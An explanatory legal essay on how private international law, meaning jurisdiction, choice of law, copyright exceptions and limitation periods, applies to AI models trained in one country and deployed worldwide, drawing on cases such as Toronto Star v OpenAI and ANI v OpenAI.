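# Legal Fragmentation and AI Models Trained Once and Deployed Everywhere

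## How one model falls under many countries' laws

A company trains a large AI model once and then offers it almost everywhere. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or other material and adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts that material well. The company then puts the model behind a chatbot or an app, which people in most countries can use from the day of release. Authors, publishers and photographers in dozens of countries own the copyright in much of the training material, and many of them never agreed to its use.

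No world court or world copyright statute covers a model deployed in many countries. Each country has its own rules on which foreign companies its courts can judge, which copying it excuses and how long a claimant may wait before suing. Courts handle private disputes that cross borders through private international law (also called conflict of laws), which works by tying events to places. Training is hard to tie to a place. Poesen, a lecturer in private international law, argues in *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that training activities "lack any real geographical touchdown". Most court cases so far concern copyright, but privacy and product liability claims against a developer meet similar difficulties.

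### The stages of a model's life

Copyright applies to individual acts, chiefly copying, rather than to a model as a whole, and each act has a place and a date. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the fullest official account of the acts involved in making a model.

A model starts to fall under many countries' laws when its developer collects training data. Developers run automated programs that download web pages in bulk, or they download an existing collection. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds more than 250 billion pages from 17 years of crawling. Scraped datasets like it made up 82% by weight of the training mix for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Some developers have also taken whole books from pirate libraries. The server that hosts a page and the machine that receives the copy may be in different countries.

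Developers often train models on data that someone else collected. The Pile, a text dataset that several developers have used, combines 22 smaller sets, one of which held 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Anyone who trains on the Pile makes new copies of books that someone else had already copied, probably in another place. With the image dataset LAION-5B, the makers downloaded the pictures, discarded them, and left each later user to download them again. Two parties therefore copy the same photograph, possibly years apart and on different continents.

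Engineers then store and process the data. They filter out poor material, strip menus and "next" buttons from web pages, convert formats and merge datasets, making further copies at nearly every step. The Copyright Office considers it clear that this work engages the owner's right of reproduction, and deleting the files afterwards does not change that. The copying may still be lawful if an exception applies. Major developers often keep their datasets for later projects, so a copy from 2021 may still be in use years later.

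To train the model, engineers copy the dataset onto faster storage, and the machines load it in batches, briefly copying each work or large parts of it. In the United States, whether these brief reproductions legally count as copies depends on how long they last. One appeals court held that 1.2 seconds in a buffer was too short. This may matter little, because developers make many longer-lived copies anyway.

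Training also rarely happens in a single stage or under a single developer. After Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it published the weights, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. There may be several correct answers to who trained such a model, and where.

The finished weights must then be stored somewhere, and developers and copyright owners disagree about whether they contain the works used in training. Google told the Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training data. The Office sees a strong argument that a model does contain copies of works it can reproduce almost exactly without the user supplying them. If the Office is right, anyone who copies the weights may also be copying the works in them, even if they had no part in the training. This issue came before an English court in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

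How widely a model's weights spread depends on the developer's business. OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on cloud servers and send users only the answers, so the weights may never leave a handful of data centres. Apple ships smaller models inside its devices. Meta, Microsoft and Google have released some models for anyone to download, and each person who downloads one makes a new copy of the weights in their own country. Users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than 6 million times in a single month.

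Last, the model answers users. Its output, the text or image it produces, appears wherever the user is. Many products also search the web while they answer. The system fetches the full text of several pages and gives it to the model as extra context. This makes new copies on the date of the question, possibly of articles published after training ended.

A developer's offices, the websites it wants to read, the computers it rents and its customers can all be in different countries. Poesen adds that servers can be moved essentially anywhere and are often spread across more than one country.

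### An example

Suppose that on 1 March 2021 a developer in California copies a publisher's articles from servers in the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Germany to machines in the United States, where it also trains its model. It releases a chatbot worldwide on 1 December 2022. On 1 September 2023 the publisher learns that the developer used its articles.

That is five countries before anyone has typed a question into the chatbot. After the release, every country with users joins them.

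### Four questions, in order

Judges take such disputes in a settled order. *When Private International Law Meets Intellectual Property Law* (Bennett and Granata, 2019), a guide by two judges for other judges, starts with which court decides, then covers which laws apply, and ends with whether a court in another country will enforce the judgment. In a claim over AI training, the choice of law raises two further questions, so a publisher has to get through four questions before it can win a judgment to enforce.

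1. Which court can hear the claim? This is jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a claim against a particular defendant. The Californian developer's home courts are the obvious candidate. The publisher may prefer a court in a country where its articles sat on a server or where people use the chatbot.
2. Whose law does that court apply? The applicable law need not be the court's own. A judge can end up deciding a case under a foreign statute, and in most common-law countries the parties then have to prove what the foreign law is, usually through expert witnesses.
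3. Which exception, if any, excuses the copying? The United States has fair use, an open-ended defence that courts decide case by case on four statutory factors. The UK, Canada and India have fair dealing, which is open only to purposes that the statute lists. Germany, like the rest of the EU, has text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying for automated analysis. Owners can opt out of the one that commercial developers rely on.
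4. Is the claim in time? Every system sets a limitation period, after which a claimant can no longer sue. In some the clock starts at accrual, the moment the claim comes into being. Others have a discovery rule, under which it starts when the claimant knew or should have known of the wrong. For the copying in the example, those starting points could lie as much as thirty months apart.

The order of these questions matters. If a country's courts have no power over the developer, that country's exceptions are irrelevant, at least in those courts. A court must also decide which country's law applies before it can decide whether an exception applies, because the exceptions are part of that law.

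### Territoriality and the law of the protecting country

Most of the difficulty comes from the second question, which arises from territoriality, the principle that a country's copyright law covers only acts done on its territory. An author owns a set of national copyrights rather than a single worldwide one. The French copyright in her novel covers only copying in France, and the Indian one covers only copying in India.

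The Berne Convention of 1886, the main copyright treaty, links this bundle of national rights. The World Intellectual Property Organization administers it. Under Article 5(1), each member country must give authors from other members the rights it gives its own nationals. Bennett and Granata give the example of a Senegalese author whose book was first published in Côte d'Ivoire. If someone infringes the copyright in France, French courts must treat the author like a French author who published in France.

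Article 5(2) adds that this protection requires no registration or other formality and does not depend on protection in the work's country of origin. Its most important provision for AI is that the extent of protection and the remedies are "governed exclusively by the laws of the country where protection is claimed".

The Berne Convention's phrase "the country where protection is claimed" usually means the country for which the author seeks protection, which may not be the country where the author sues. WIPO's *Guide to the Berne Convention* (1978) explains that an author normally sues where the infringement happened but may prefer another country, for instance because the defendant has assets there that a court could seize to pay the damages. If a publisher sues in California over copying that it alleges took place in India, it is claiming protection for India, so the court would judge infringement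 by Indian law. Lawyers call this rule the law of the protecting country, or *lex loci protectionis*.

Bennett and Granata report that it is debatable whether Article 5(2) itself lays down that rule, but the answer matters less in practice than one might expect. The EU wrote the rule into Article 8(1) of its Rome II Regulation, which covers obligations that do not arise from a contract, and the parties cannot agree on a different law. Courts in common-law countries usually apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred, and Bennett and Granata consider the practical outcome largely similar. *International Law Association's Guidelines on Intellectual Property and Private International Law*, by Ancel, Binctin and colleagues, also confirms the traditional rule.

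Poesen separates the rule and the principle, which are easily confused, into two steps. Suppose the publisher sues the Californian developer under German copyright. Under the rule, the court applies German law, because Germany is the country for which the publisher claims protection. Under the principle, German copyright covers only acts in Germany. If the only copying took place on American machines, the publisher has no claim under German copyright, though it could still rely on its American copyright.

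Milejska (2026) argues in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence* that a German court hearing a claim over training in the United States must apply American law, because the copying happened there, and so must decide whether the copying was fair use.

The choice between Poesen's and Milejska's accounts changes what the parties argue about. Under Poesen's, a claim under German copyright fails before anyone raises fair use, while under Milejska's, fair use decides the case. Poesen's account seems closer to the wording of Article 8(1), which points to the country *for which* the claimant seeks protection, whereas Milejska's resembles the common-law rule about the place of the wrong. Both accounts assume that the court can say where the copying happened, but a download from a German server to an American machine involves both countries. Location is also at issue in the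 Indian news agency ANI's suit against OpenAI.

Lawmakers can choose to apply one country's law to an activity that reaches many countries at once. For satellite broadcasts, an EU directive applies only the law of the member state from which the broadcaster sends the signal up to the satellite. AI models have no agreed equivalent of that place of transmission.

That is why the question of whether a model is lawful has no single answer. In the example, American law would ordinarily decide whether the developer could copy the articles onto its American machines and train on them. A chatbot answer that repeats a paragraph to a reader in Toronto raises a question of Canadian law, and the same paragraph shown in Mumbai raises one of Indian law. A court could find the training lawful and the answer infringing. Two courts could also reach different conclusions about the same answer without either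 being wrong, because each would be applying a different statute to a different act. A court can decide the narrower question of whether a particular person infringed a particular country's copyright by a specific act at a specific place and time.

### Forum shopping and regulatory arbitrage

When courts in several countries have jurisdiction over a claim, the claimant can choose the most favourable one, a practice known as forum shopping. Developers can engage in regulatory arbitrage by choosing where to incorporate, or where to train or release a model, so that lighter rules apply.

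The literature does not always distinguish choosing a court from moving an activity to change which law applies to it. Poesen uses "forum shopping" for developers who move their training abroad, such as a company that trains in a lenient country to avoid strict copyright law at home, then sells the finished model at home. The company changes which law covers the copying by changing where the copying takes place, without choosing a court.

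A claimant chooses a court after the harm, when the facts are fixed. In principle, this choice does not change which law applies, so a court in London and a court in Delhi should both apply Indian copyright law to copying in India. The choice still matters because every court follows its own procedure and usually its own way of classifying the legal issue. A developer, by contrast, arranges its affairs before the harm, and in doing so can change which country's copyright law the claimant can rely on.

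Poesen says the offshoring problem is more than hypothetical. His evidence is that developers have an incentive to train outside the EU, because the EU lets copyright owners opt out of commercial text and data mining while the United States relies on fair use. He names no developer that moved for this reason. It is also hard to infer a developer's motive from where it trains. The developer in the example may train in the United States simply because it is an American company, but under territoriality the same law governs its copying and that of a European rival that went there to escape the opt-out.

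## Which courts can hear a claim against a foreign developer

A claimant can nearly always sue a company in its home courts. Under the EU's main jurisdiction law, the Brussels I *bis* Regulation, the courts of a defendant's home country can hear claims about harm it caused anywhere. American courts treat a corporation as at home in the state where it incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, so the Californian developer in the example could not dispute a Californian court's power over it. It is much less clear whether a court in London, Toronto or Munich has power over a company that has no office there and only reaches people over the internet.

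For two decades before chatbots existed, judges disagreed about when a court can hear a claim against a foreign defendant, mostly in disputes over websites. Some applied an accessibility test, under which a court has jurisdiction if people in its territory can open the site. Others applied a targeting test, which requires that the defendant in some way aimed its conduct at the territory. The choice of test matters a great deal for an AI developer, because a chatbot released worldwide is accessible almost everywhere but may not target any particular place.

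### Websites that anyone could open

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups, LICRA and the UEJF, sued Yahoo! in Paris because French users could view Nazi memorabilia for sale on its American auction site. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects. Yahoo! replied that its servers were in the United States, that it ran the site for Americans and that the First Amendment protected it. The Paris judge held that the harm occurred in France, where people saw the pages. The judge also noted that Yahoo! showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so the company knew they were there.

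Yahoo! said it could not keep French users out. Three experts told the judge that the company could identify about 70 percent of them from their internet addresses, and close to 90 percent if it also asked users for their nationality. In November 2000 the judge gave Yahoo! three months to block access, after which it would owe 100,000 francs a day.

The company then asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States, which raised the reverse question of whether an American court had power over two French associations. In 2006 eight of eleven judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it did, because the associations had obtained orders requiring a Californian company to act in California. The court still dismissed Yahoo!'s case, because three of those eight judges thought the dispute was not ripe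 for decision, and they formed a majority with the three judges who found no jurisdiction.

Australia's High Court came close to a pure accessibility rule in *Dow Jones v Gutnick* (2002). Joseph Gutnick, a businessman, sued the American publisher Dow Jones in Victoria over an article in *Barron's* magazine, which Dow Jones had put online from servers in New Jersey. The court held that an online article is published wherever a reader downloads it, because defamation damages a reputation where someone reads the words. It rejected Dow Jones's argument that publication happened where it uploaded the article. Gutnick lived in Victoria, had a reputation there and sued only for the damage done there, and the case went ahead in Victoria under Victorian law.

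Dow Jones had warned that publishers would have to check every article against the libel law of every country. The judges found this unrealistic, since a publisher who names a person can nearly always work out where that person lives and which law they might rely on. This reasoning does not carry over to AI training, because a developer that copies billions of web pages has no list of the people whose works it is copying or of where they live.

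### The American requirement of aim

Under the US Constitution, a state's courts can hear a claim against an outsider only if the outsider has deliberately created contacts with the state and the claim relates to those contacts.

The leading case on harm done from a distance is *Calder v Jones* (1984), in which the actress Shirley Jones sued the *National Enquirer* in California over an article that its staff had written and edited in Florida. The reporter and the editor argued that they had no more control over where the paper sold than a welder has over where a boiler ends up. The US Supreme Court upheld California's jurisdiction over both because they had aimed their conduct at the state. Their article used Californian sources to describe a Californian's career there, and the paper sold about 600,000 copies a week in the state.

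A Pennsylvania district court tried to adapt these ideas to websites in *Zippo Manufacturing v Zippo Dot Com* (1997). The maker of Zippo lighters sued a Californian internet news service that used its name. The judge proposed a sliding scale. At one end, jurisdiction is proper over companies that make contracts with the state's residents over the internet. At the other, a passive site that only posts information does not support jurisdiction. For sites in between, the result depends on how interactive and how commercial they are. Zippo Dot Com had about 3,000 paying subscribers in Pennsylvania, and the court rejected its objection to jurisdiction. Courts used the scale widely for some years, but it is less useful now that almost every site is interactive. A chatbot with paid subscriptions would fall at the active end in all fifty states.

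Many judges therefore went back to *Calder* and required some special focus on the state. On that view, a company that treats every state alike has aimed at none of them, which favors businesses that operate everywhere. The Ninth Circuit abandoned this reading in *Briskin v Shopify* (2025). Brandon Briskin, a Californian, had bought sportswear on his phone from a shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to process payments. He alleged that Shopify had installed tracking software on his phone and built a profile of him without his consent. A three-judge panel threw the case out because Shopify's platform worked the same way across the country. A larger bench reversed that decision by ten votes to one. The majority held that a company aims at California when it knowingly takes data from a device there as part of its regular business, even if it does the same in every other state. The lone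 dissenter, Judge Callahan, objected that jurisdiction would now depend on where customers took their phones.

*Briskin* moved American law some way towards treating accessibility as enough for jurisdiction, but not all the way. Shopify had acted on a device that it knew was in California. A foreign developer whose model answers a paying Californian's questions is in a similar position. A developer that copied a Californian's blog from a server in Virginia has a better argument that it did not aim its conduct at anyone in California. *Briskin* binds only the courts of the Ninth Circuit. In 2024, before that ruling, music publishers sued Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude chatbot, over song lyrics in a federal court in Nashville. The court held that it had no jurisdiction over Anthropic and sent the case to California.

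### Accessibility with a cap in the European Union

EU law allows a claimant to sue in the defendant's home country or, under Article 7(2) of Brussels I *bis*, in the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted that place to cover both where the defendant acted and where the damage arose.

In *Pinckney* (2013) a songwriter living in Toulouse discovered that an Austrian company had pressed CDs of his songs without permission, and that British companies were selling them on websites he could open at home. He sued the Austrian company in Toulouse. The Court held that the French court could hear the claim even if the seller had not directed its activity at France, so long as someone there could buy the CDs and French copyright protected the songs. But the French court could award damages only for harm within France.

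*Hejduk* (2015) extended the rule to a website that sold nothing. Pez Hejduk, an Austrian photographer, sued a German energy agency in a Vienna court for putting her architectural photographs on its site. The agency pointed out that its address ended in .de and that it did not aim the site at Austrians. The Court held that the Vienna court had jurisdiction anyway because the site was accessible in Austria, but again only over the damage there. To recover for all the damage at once, Hejduk would have had to sue in Germany, where the agency had its seat and had decided to put the pictures online.

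*Pinckney* looks like a good analogy for AI. The Austrian company made the discs in one country and other companies took them to another, much as a developer publishes model weights that others build into products. But both rulings concerned defendants based in the EU. For defendants based elsewhere, Article 6 mostly leaves jurisdiction to each member state's own rules, some of which are generous to claimants. Article 14 of the French Civil Code, for example, lets a French claimant sue a foreigner in France based only on the claimant's nationality. If a developer has a European subsidiary that runs its service there, the EU rules apply, at least to that subsidiary.

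The cap limits what a European claim over a chatbot can be worth. A French court with jurisdiction only because the chatbot is accessible in France can award damages for answers shown to users in France, but not for answers shown in Spain. Each national court can award part of the damages, and the largest part for training may fall to a court outside the EU.

### *Toronto Star v OpenAI*

The fullest ruling on how these ideas apply to a model developer comes from Canada. In 2024 the country's main news organisations, including the *Toronto Star*, Postmedia, the *Globe and Mail*, the Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in the Ontario Superior Court. They alleged that OpenAI had scraped their sites to train and run the models behind ChatGPT, and claimed copyright infringement, circumvention of technical protections, breach of their websites' terms of use, and unjust enrichment.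 OpenAI asked the court to stop the case, arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over the subject matter or the OpenAI companies and that, even if it did, the case belonged in the United States.

Justice Kimmel ruled in November 2025. Sookman (2026), in *ALAI Copyright*, an annual review of Canadian cases, reprints much of the decision.

Kimmel first dealt with subject-matter jurisdiction, a court's authority over a type of dispute. OpenAI argued that the Ontario court lacked it because Canada's Copyright Act does not reach acts abroad. Kimmel answered that a superior court can hear any kind of claim unless a statute or an arbitration agreement removes that power, which the Copyright Act does not. Whether the Act covers what OpenAI did was a separate issue. OpenAI could have raised it under rule 21 of Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a court to strike out a claim that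 is bad in law. Kimmel presumed that OpenAI deliberately avoided this, because a defendant who argues the merits may be taken to have accepted the court's authority, or "attorned".

The larger dispute was over personal jurisdiction. Canadian courts require a real and substantial connection between the dispute and the province. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the current form of this test in *Club Resorts v Van Breda* (2012), a case about Canadians hurt at Cuban resorts. The claimant must first show one of several presumptive factors, any of which is normally enough. The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak. At the jurisdiction stage, the claimant needs only a good arguable case, which is well short of proof.

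The publishers' law firm, Lenczner Slaght, set out the findings in *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025). Three of the factors were decisive.

| Presumptive factor | What Kimmel found |
|---|---|
| The defendant lives or has its seat in the province | Played no part |
| The defendant carries on business there | Met: OpenAI companies ran crawlers that collected data from Canadian sites, advertised to and contracted with Ontario customers, and improved their models with Ontario users' prompts |
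| The defendant committed the wrong there | Good arguable case that the crawling, scraping and training had enough connection to Ontario |
| Someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute | Good arguable case, through the terms of use on the publishers' websites |
| Property connected with the claim is there | Played no part |

A claimant has to meet the test separately for each defendant. A few months before Kimmel's decision, the Supreme Court of Canada had applied the test strictly in *Sinclair v Venezia Turismo*, holding that Ontario courts had no jurisdiction over foreign companies sued by a Canadian traveller injured abroad (*Judgment on appeal*, 2025). Kimmel assessed each OpenAI company separately and dismissed the claims against four. The claims continued against OpenAI Inc, OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI LLC, OpenAI Holdings, OAI Corporation and OpenAI Global. Some of these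 six ran the crawlers, the products and the customer contracts. For unjust enrichment, it also mattered that some had profited from what their subsidiaries did in Ontario.

#### Where the copying happened

The second factor raised the hardest question in the case. OpenAI acknowledged that a small minority of the relevant websites had been on Canadian servers, at least in the earlier years, but argued that this was irrelevant. It said the court should look instead at the location of the machines that received the requests and sent the responses, and of the specialised computer clusters that trained its models. It said all of these were mostly or entirely outside Canada.

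Kimmel noticed that OpenAI's own evidence showed, at most, that the data was unlikely to pass through Ontario in most of the publishers' scenarios, and in one scenario it clearly did. OpenAI also read the claim as covering only the copying done for training. Kimmel read it more broadly, because the publishers had also alleged that OpenAI hosted its models at a Microsoft data centre in Toronto, sold services built on them to Canadians, and gave the models continuing access to the publishers' articles while they answered questions.

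Kimmel relied on *SOCAN v Canadian Association of Internet Providers* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that Canada can have a sufficient connection to an internet transmission if it is sent from or received in Canada. On that reasoning, Ontario had a sufficient connection if OpenAI took articles from Canadian servers or sent copies back into Canada.

Sookman, a Canadian copyright lawyer, thinks this stretched the precedent. *SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work to the public, and a communication can be sent from one place and received in another. But two later decisions, *Sirius* (2010) and *Maier Estate* (2024), hold that the only relevant place for copying is where someone fixes the copy in material form. On that view, a crawler that reads a page on a Toronto server and saves it in Texas makes no copy in Canada.

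This objection seems strong against the scraping part of the ruling. It is much weaker against the allegation about the Toronto data centre because, if a model counts as a copy, the copying there would take place in Canada even under the stricter rule.

Sookman also attacks the finding that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario, because the finding rested entirely on virtual activity. Kimmel followed *Equustek*, in which courts in British Columbia had found jurisdiction over Google because its crawler gathered data there and it sold advertising to local customers. Sookman cites two later Supreme Court rulings as requiring a physical presence. *Van Breda* gives some support to both sides. The judges wrote that a website accessible in the province is not enough to count as doing business there, but they expressly left open whether online trade might be. OpenAI had customers in Ontario as well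 as a website, so Kimmel was ruling on a question they had not decided.

OpenAI appealed. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on 13 November 2026, according to *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) by The Canadian Press, which is one of the claimants. The suit therefore continues in Ontario against the six companies, two years after it began, and the court has not yet decided whether they infringed copyright.

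Other Canadian claimants sued without waiting for that result. VerticalScope filed a claim against OpenAI in May over the scraping of content to train GPT models (Mach, *VerticalScope sues OpenAI*, 2026). In October a coalition including the country's largest newspapers sued Anthropic in an Ontario court (The Canadian Press, *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company Anthropic in Ontario*, 2026).

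### When a court sends the case elsewhere

Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, common-law judges who have jurisdiction over a case may still decline it because a court in another country is better placed to try it. They consider factors such as where the witnesses and documents are, which law applies, whether parallel suits are under way and how easily the winner could enforce a judgment.

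Countries differ on when a court can decline a case because a foreign court is better placed to hear it, a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*. In Canada and England, the defendant must show that another forum is clearly more appropriate. Australian courts favour the claimant more, keeping a case unless the defendant shows that the Australian court is a clearly inappropriate forum, which Dow Jones failed to do in *Gutnick*. The doctrine hardly exists in the EU. The Court of Justice held in *Owusu v Jackson* (2005) that a court with jurisdiction based on the defendant's domicile cannot decline a case because a non-EU court would be more convenient. The current regulation allows only narrow exceptions, mostly for cases already under way elsewhere.

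OpenAI had plausible reasons for preferring the United States, since its engineers, its records and most of its computers are there. Kimmel held that OpenAI had not met its burden and that the factors favoured Ontario. Kimmel wrote that the fair working of the legal system favours letting "Canadian authors of Canadian-created Works" bring claims under Canadian law in Canada, once the court has jurisdiction over the defendants. If the case had gone to California, an American judge would have had to decide what Canadian copyright law requires.

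American judges use the doctrine too, and may apply it to a foreign publisher that sues in the United States. In *Piper Aircraft v Reyno* (1981), about a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less deference than a local one's. It added that the other country's law being less favourable to the claimant should ordinarily carry little weight. *Piper* is less of an obstacle to a Canadian or Indian publisher that sues a developer in California, because the developer is based there and so is most of the evidence. In *Boosey & Hawkes v Disney* (1998), a music publisher had sued in New York, under the copyright laws of at least eighteen countries, over the use of Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring* on home videos of *Fantasia*. The trial judge thought those claims belonged abroad, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision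 and held that having to apply foreign law is not by itself a reason to send a case away.

A publisher with claims in many countries might therefore do best to bring them all in the developer's home court, though it would give up having local judges hear them. Few claimants against AI developers have tried this.

### Terms of use that name a court

Companies often try to settle jurisdiction in advance with a forum-selection clause, a contract term that names the court for any dispute. OpenAI's standard terms for users outside Europe name the courts of San Francisco.

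Between businesses, judges usually enforce a clause that names the courts where disputes must be heard. The US Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that a valid clause should control in all but exceptional cases, and Canadian courts require a "strong cause" before they let a party out of one. Canadian courts are less strict with consumers. In *Douez v Facebook* (2017), a woman in British Columbia sued over Facebook's use of her name and picture in advertisements, although its terms named the courts of Santa Clara County, California. A narrow majority of the Supreme Court of Canada let her sue at home, partly because Facebook had offered the terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and the claim concerned privacy rights protected by provincial statute. In the EU, a business that directs its services at a consumer's country generally cannot use standard terms to take away the consumer's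 right to sue there.

A forum clause in a chatbot's terms ordinarily does not bind an author who has never used the chatbot. An author whose books the developer took from a pirate library, for example, has no contract with the developer. But a person who claims a benefit under a contract, or who takes over one side's rights, may have to accept its forum clause. Some American courts also bind outsiders whose dealings are closely related to the contract, such as a parent company that helped negotiate it.

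A publisher's employee might open an account to check whether the chatbot repeats the publisher's articles. If the terms of service require disputes to be heard in the developer's home court, the developer can argue that the employee accepted them on the publisher's behalf. That argument is stronger for a claim about the answers the employee received than for one about copying that took place years before the account existed, unless the clause covers any dispute between the parties. The publisher could reduce this risk by having an outside investigator run the tests, although a court might treat the investigator as the publisher's agent.

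Website terms can also work against the developer. The Canadian publishers say OpenAI accepted their sites' terms of use by sending its crawlers there. Lawyers call an agreement made just by using a site "browsewrap", while a "clickwrap" agreement requires the user to press a button. Kimmel found a good arguable case that the terms were binding, relying on *Century 21 v Rogers* (2011), in which a British Columbia judge enforced browsewrap terms against a company that had scraped property listings. That company knew about the terms and used similar ones on its own site.

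Sookman objects that Kimmel did not ask whether OpenAI knew of the publishers' terms, how prominent they were, or how an automated crawler can accept an offer. He points to a 2016 Federal Court decision that refused to hold readers of a paywalled news service to terms the publisher had not brought to their attention. Knowledge is the central issue in both Canadian cases. A large developer would find it hard to claim not to know that news sites restrict commercial scraping, but that general knowledge does not mean it saw and accepted a particular site's terms. Whether it accepted them matters for jurisdiction because each contract made in Ontario is a separate presumptive factor, regardless of where any copying took place.

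### Foreign developers in American courts

American companies have also sued foreign developers in American courts. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose Hailuo AI service makes short videos from written instructions, in federal court in Los Angeles. The studios alleged that users could get videos of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions by asking for them, and that MiniMax had used those characters to advertise the service, which it promoted as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket".

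American courts can establish jurisdiction over a company like MiniMax in two ways. The first is the ordinary state-by-state test, which *Briskin* has made easier to meet in California. The second is Rule 4(k)(2) of the federal rules of procedure, which covers foreign defendants whose contacts are spread thinly across the country. If the claim arises under federal law, as copyright claims do, and no state's courts could hear it, a federal court may count the defendant's contacts with the whole United States.

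The Ninth Circuit used the second route in *Lang Van v VNG* (2022), where a Californian music company sued a Vietnamese firm whose song app was available in American app stores. The firm said it had built the app for Vietnam. The court held that it had jurisdiction because the firm had released the app in English and left it open to Americans, who had downloaded it hundreds of thousands of times. In *Fuld v PLO* (2025) the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which governs federal courts, does not limit jurisdiction in the same way as the rules that bind the states. It declined to define the outer limit.

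An AI developer that sells English-language subscriptions to Americans would find it hard to escape the jurisdiction of American courts. *Lang Van* also shows that these courts can come close to basing jurisdiction on a service merely being accessible, since the firm's main step towards the United States was choosing not to block users there. A developer can still block American users, as Yahoo! could have blocked most French ones, and would then have a much better case against jurisdiction.

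Even if a court has jurisdiction over a Chinese company, the claimant must first serve the papers, normally through China's central authority under the Hague Service Convention, which can take many months. The company may also decide not to appear and accept a default judgment.

### What a ruling on jurisdiction leaves open

Sookman separates several questions that lawyers all call "jurisdiction", including the court's authority over a type of dispute, its authority over the defendant, and the territorial scope of the statute that the claimant relies on. Kimmel decided the first two in OpenAI's case but left OpenAI free to argue later that Canada's Copyright Act does not cover copying done in the United States. OpenAI has raised similar objections to ANI's suit in Delhi.

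A second Canadian case shows that this argument can decide whether a claim goes ahead. On 24 November 2026, eleven days after OpenAI lost its appeal in Ontario, Canada's Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta over its Llama models. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court did so because the copying and training took place in the United States. Similar suits against Meta are still pending in British Columbia and Quebec.

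The two results are compatible because the Ontario courts decided that they may hear the publishers' claims, while the Federal Court decided that the authors' claims, as they had framed them, fell outside the Canadian statute. The publishers may do better because they have pleaded more than the authors' reported claims cover, including models hosted in Toronto. Even if they win on jurisdiction, they could still lose on everything OpenAI did in American data centres.

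A claimant in that position might ask the local court to apply American law instead, and some courts will. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), a dispute over replica *Star Wars* helmets, the UK Supreme Court held that an English court could decide whether a defendant in England had infringed American copyright. If a Canadian court did the same, the authors suing Meta there would have to argue about fair use before a Canadian judge, which they presumably hoped to avoid by suing at home.

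## Which country's copyright law covers training done abroad

The Canadian authors lost their claim over Meta's Llama models because the copying had taken place in the United States, as most lawyers would have expected. Poesen concludes that the applicable law in the EU also depends on where the copying happened, and thinks most other legal systems start from the same rule. In *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, Quintais (2025) also thinks copyright law regulates training primarily according to where it occurs. In 2026, though, a judge in Delhi refused to rule out applying Indian law to training on American servers, and an adviser to the EU's highest court asked whether judges should analyse a model's training and its answers together.

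### The orthodox answer, one act at a time

Poesen describes a two-step approach in which an EU court applies the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection, then asks whether the copying took place there. UK courts do the same, because the UK kept the text of Rome II when it left the EU. The first step requires no connection between the chosen law and the facts, so a court can apply the correct law and still have to dismiss the claim because the copying happened elsewhere.

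Making a model involves many separate acts of copying, and Poesen says a court should generally apply both steps to each one. In the running example, the Californian developer's crawler requested an article from a server in Germany on 1 March 2021, and a machine in the United States saved it. The only copies in Germany were the publisher's own and the momentary ones that network equipment makes as it passes data along, which EU law generally exempts. The lasting copy was made in the United States, as were the copies engineers made when they cleaned the data and trained on it. The publisher's claims about training under German, British, Canadian and Indian copyright therefore fail, and it has to rely on its American copyright.

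The answer changes if the developer moves any of these steps. If it had rented machines in Frankfurt to clean the articles before training on them elsewhere, German copyright law would cover the cleaning but not the training. If it had split the training between data centres in Texas and Norway, each country's law would cover the copies made there. A Hamburg court applied German law to the photographs that LAION, a German association, had downloaded for its image dataset, although developers elsewhere did the training.

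Poesen mentions a possible exception, which is that some countries may apply the law governing a primary infringement to a secondary one, such as dealing in a copy that someone else made. A claimant might then argue that a developer who trains on a dataset scraped by somebody else should be judged under the law of the place where the scraping happened. Lawyers disagree about whether any step in training counts as secondary infringement, and Poesen thinks it depends on how the claimant frames the case.

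A claimant who relies on a country's copyright law must show that some copying happened in that country. Getty Images dropped the training part of its English case against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

### *ANI v OpenAI* and the "terminal step"

ANI, an Indian news agency that sells its reports to other media, offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024 and sued it in the Delhi High Court the next month. ANI alleged that OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT on ANI's news without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduced its work in answers to users. The court appointed two independent advisers and let outside groups join the case. Indian publishers and the music industry supported ANI, while the Broadband India Forum and others supported OpenAI. *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026), a summary by the law firm AZB & Partners,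 gives the reasoning in detail.

Justice Amit Bansal refused an interim injunction on 24 July 2026. The Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OPCO LLC* (2026), a short order correcting a case name in the judgment, confirms the date. The suit now goes to trial, so everything he decided is provisional.

The judge first held that the court had power to hear the case. Section 62(2) of India's Copyright Act lets copyright owners sue where they themselves do business, which is generous by international standards, and ANI has its registered office in Delhi. The general rules of civil procedure also allow a suit where part of the cause of action arose, and OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT to people in Delhi and answered their questions.

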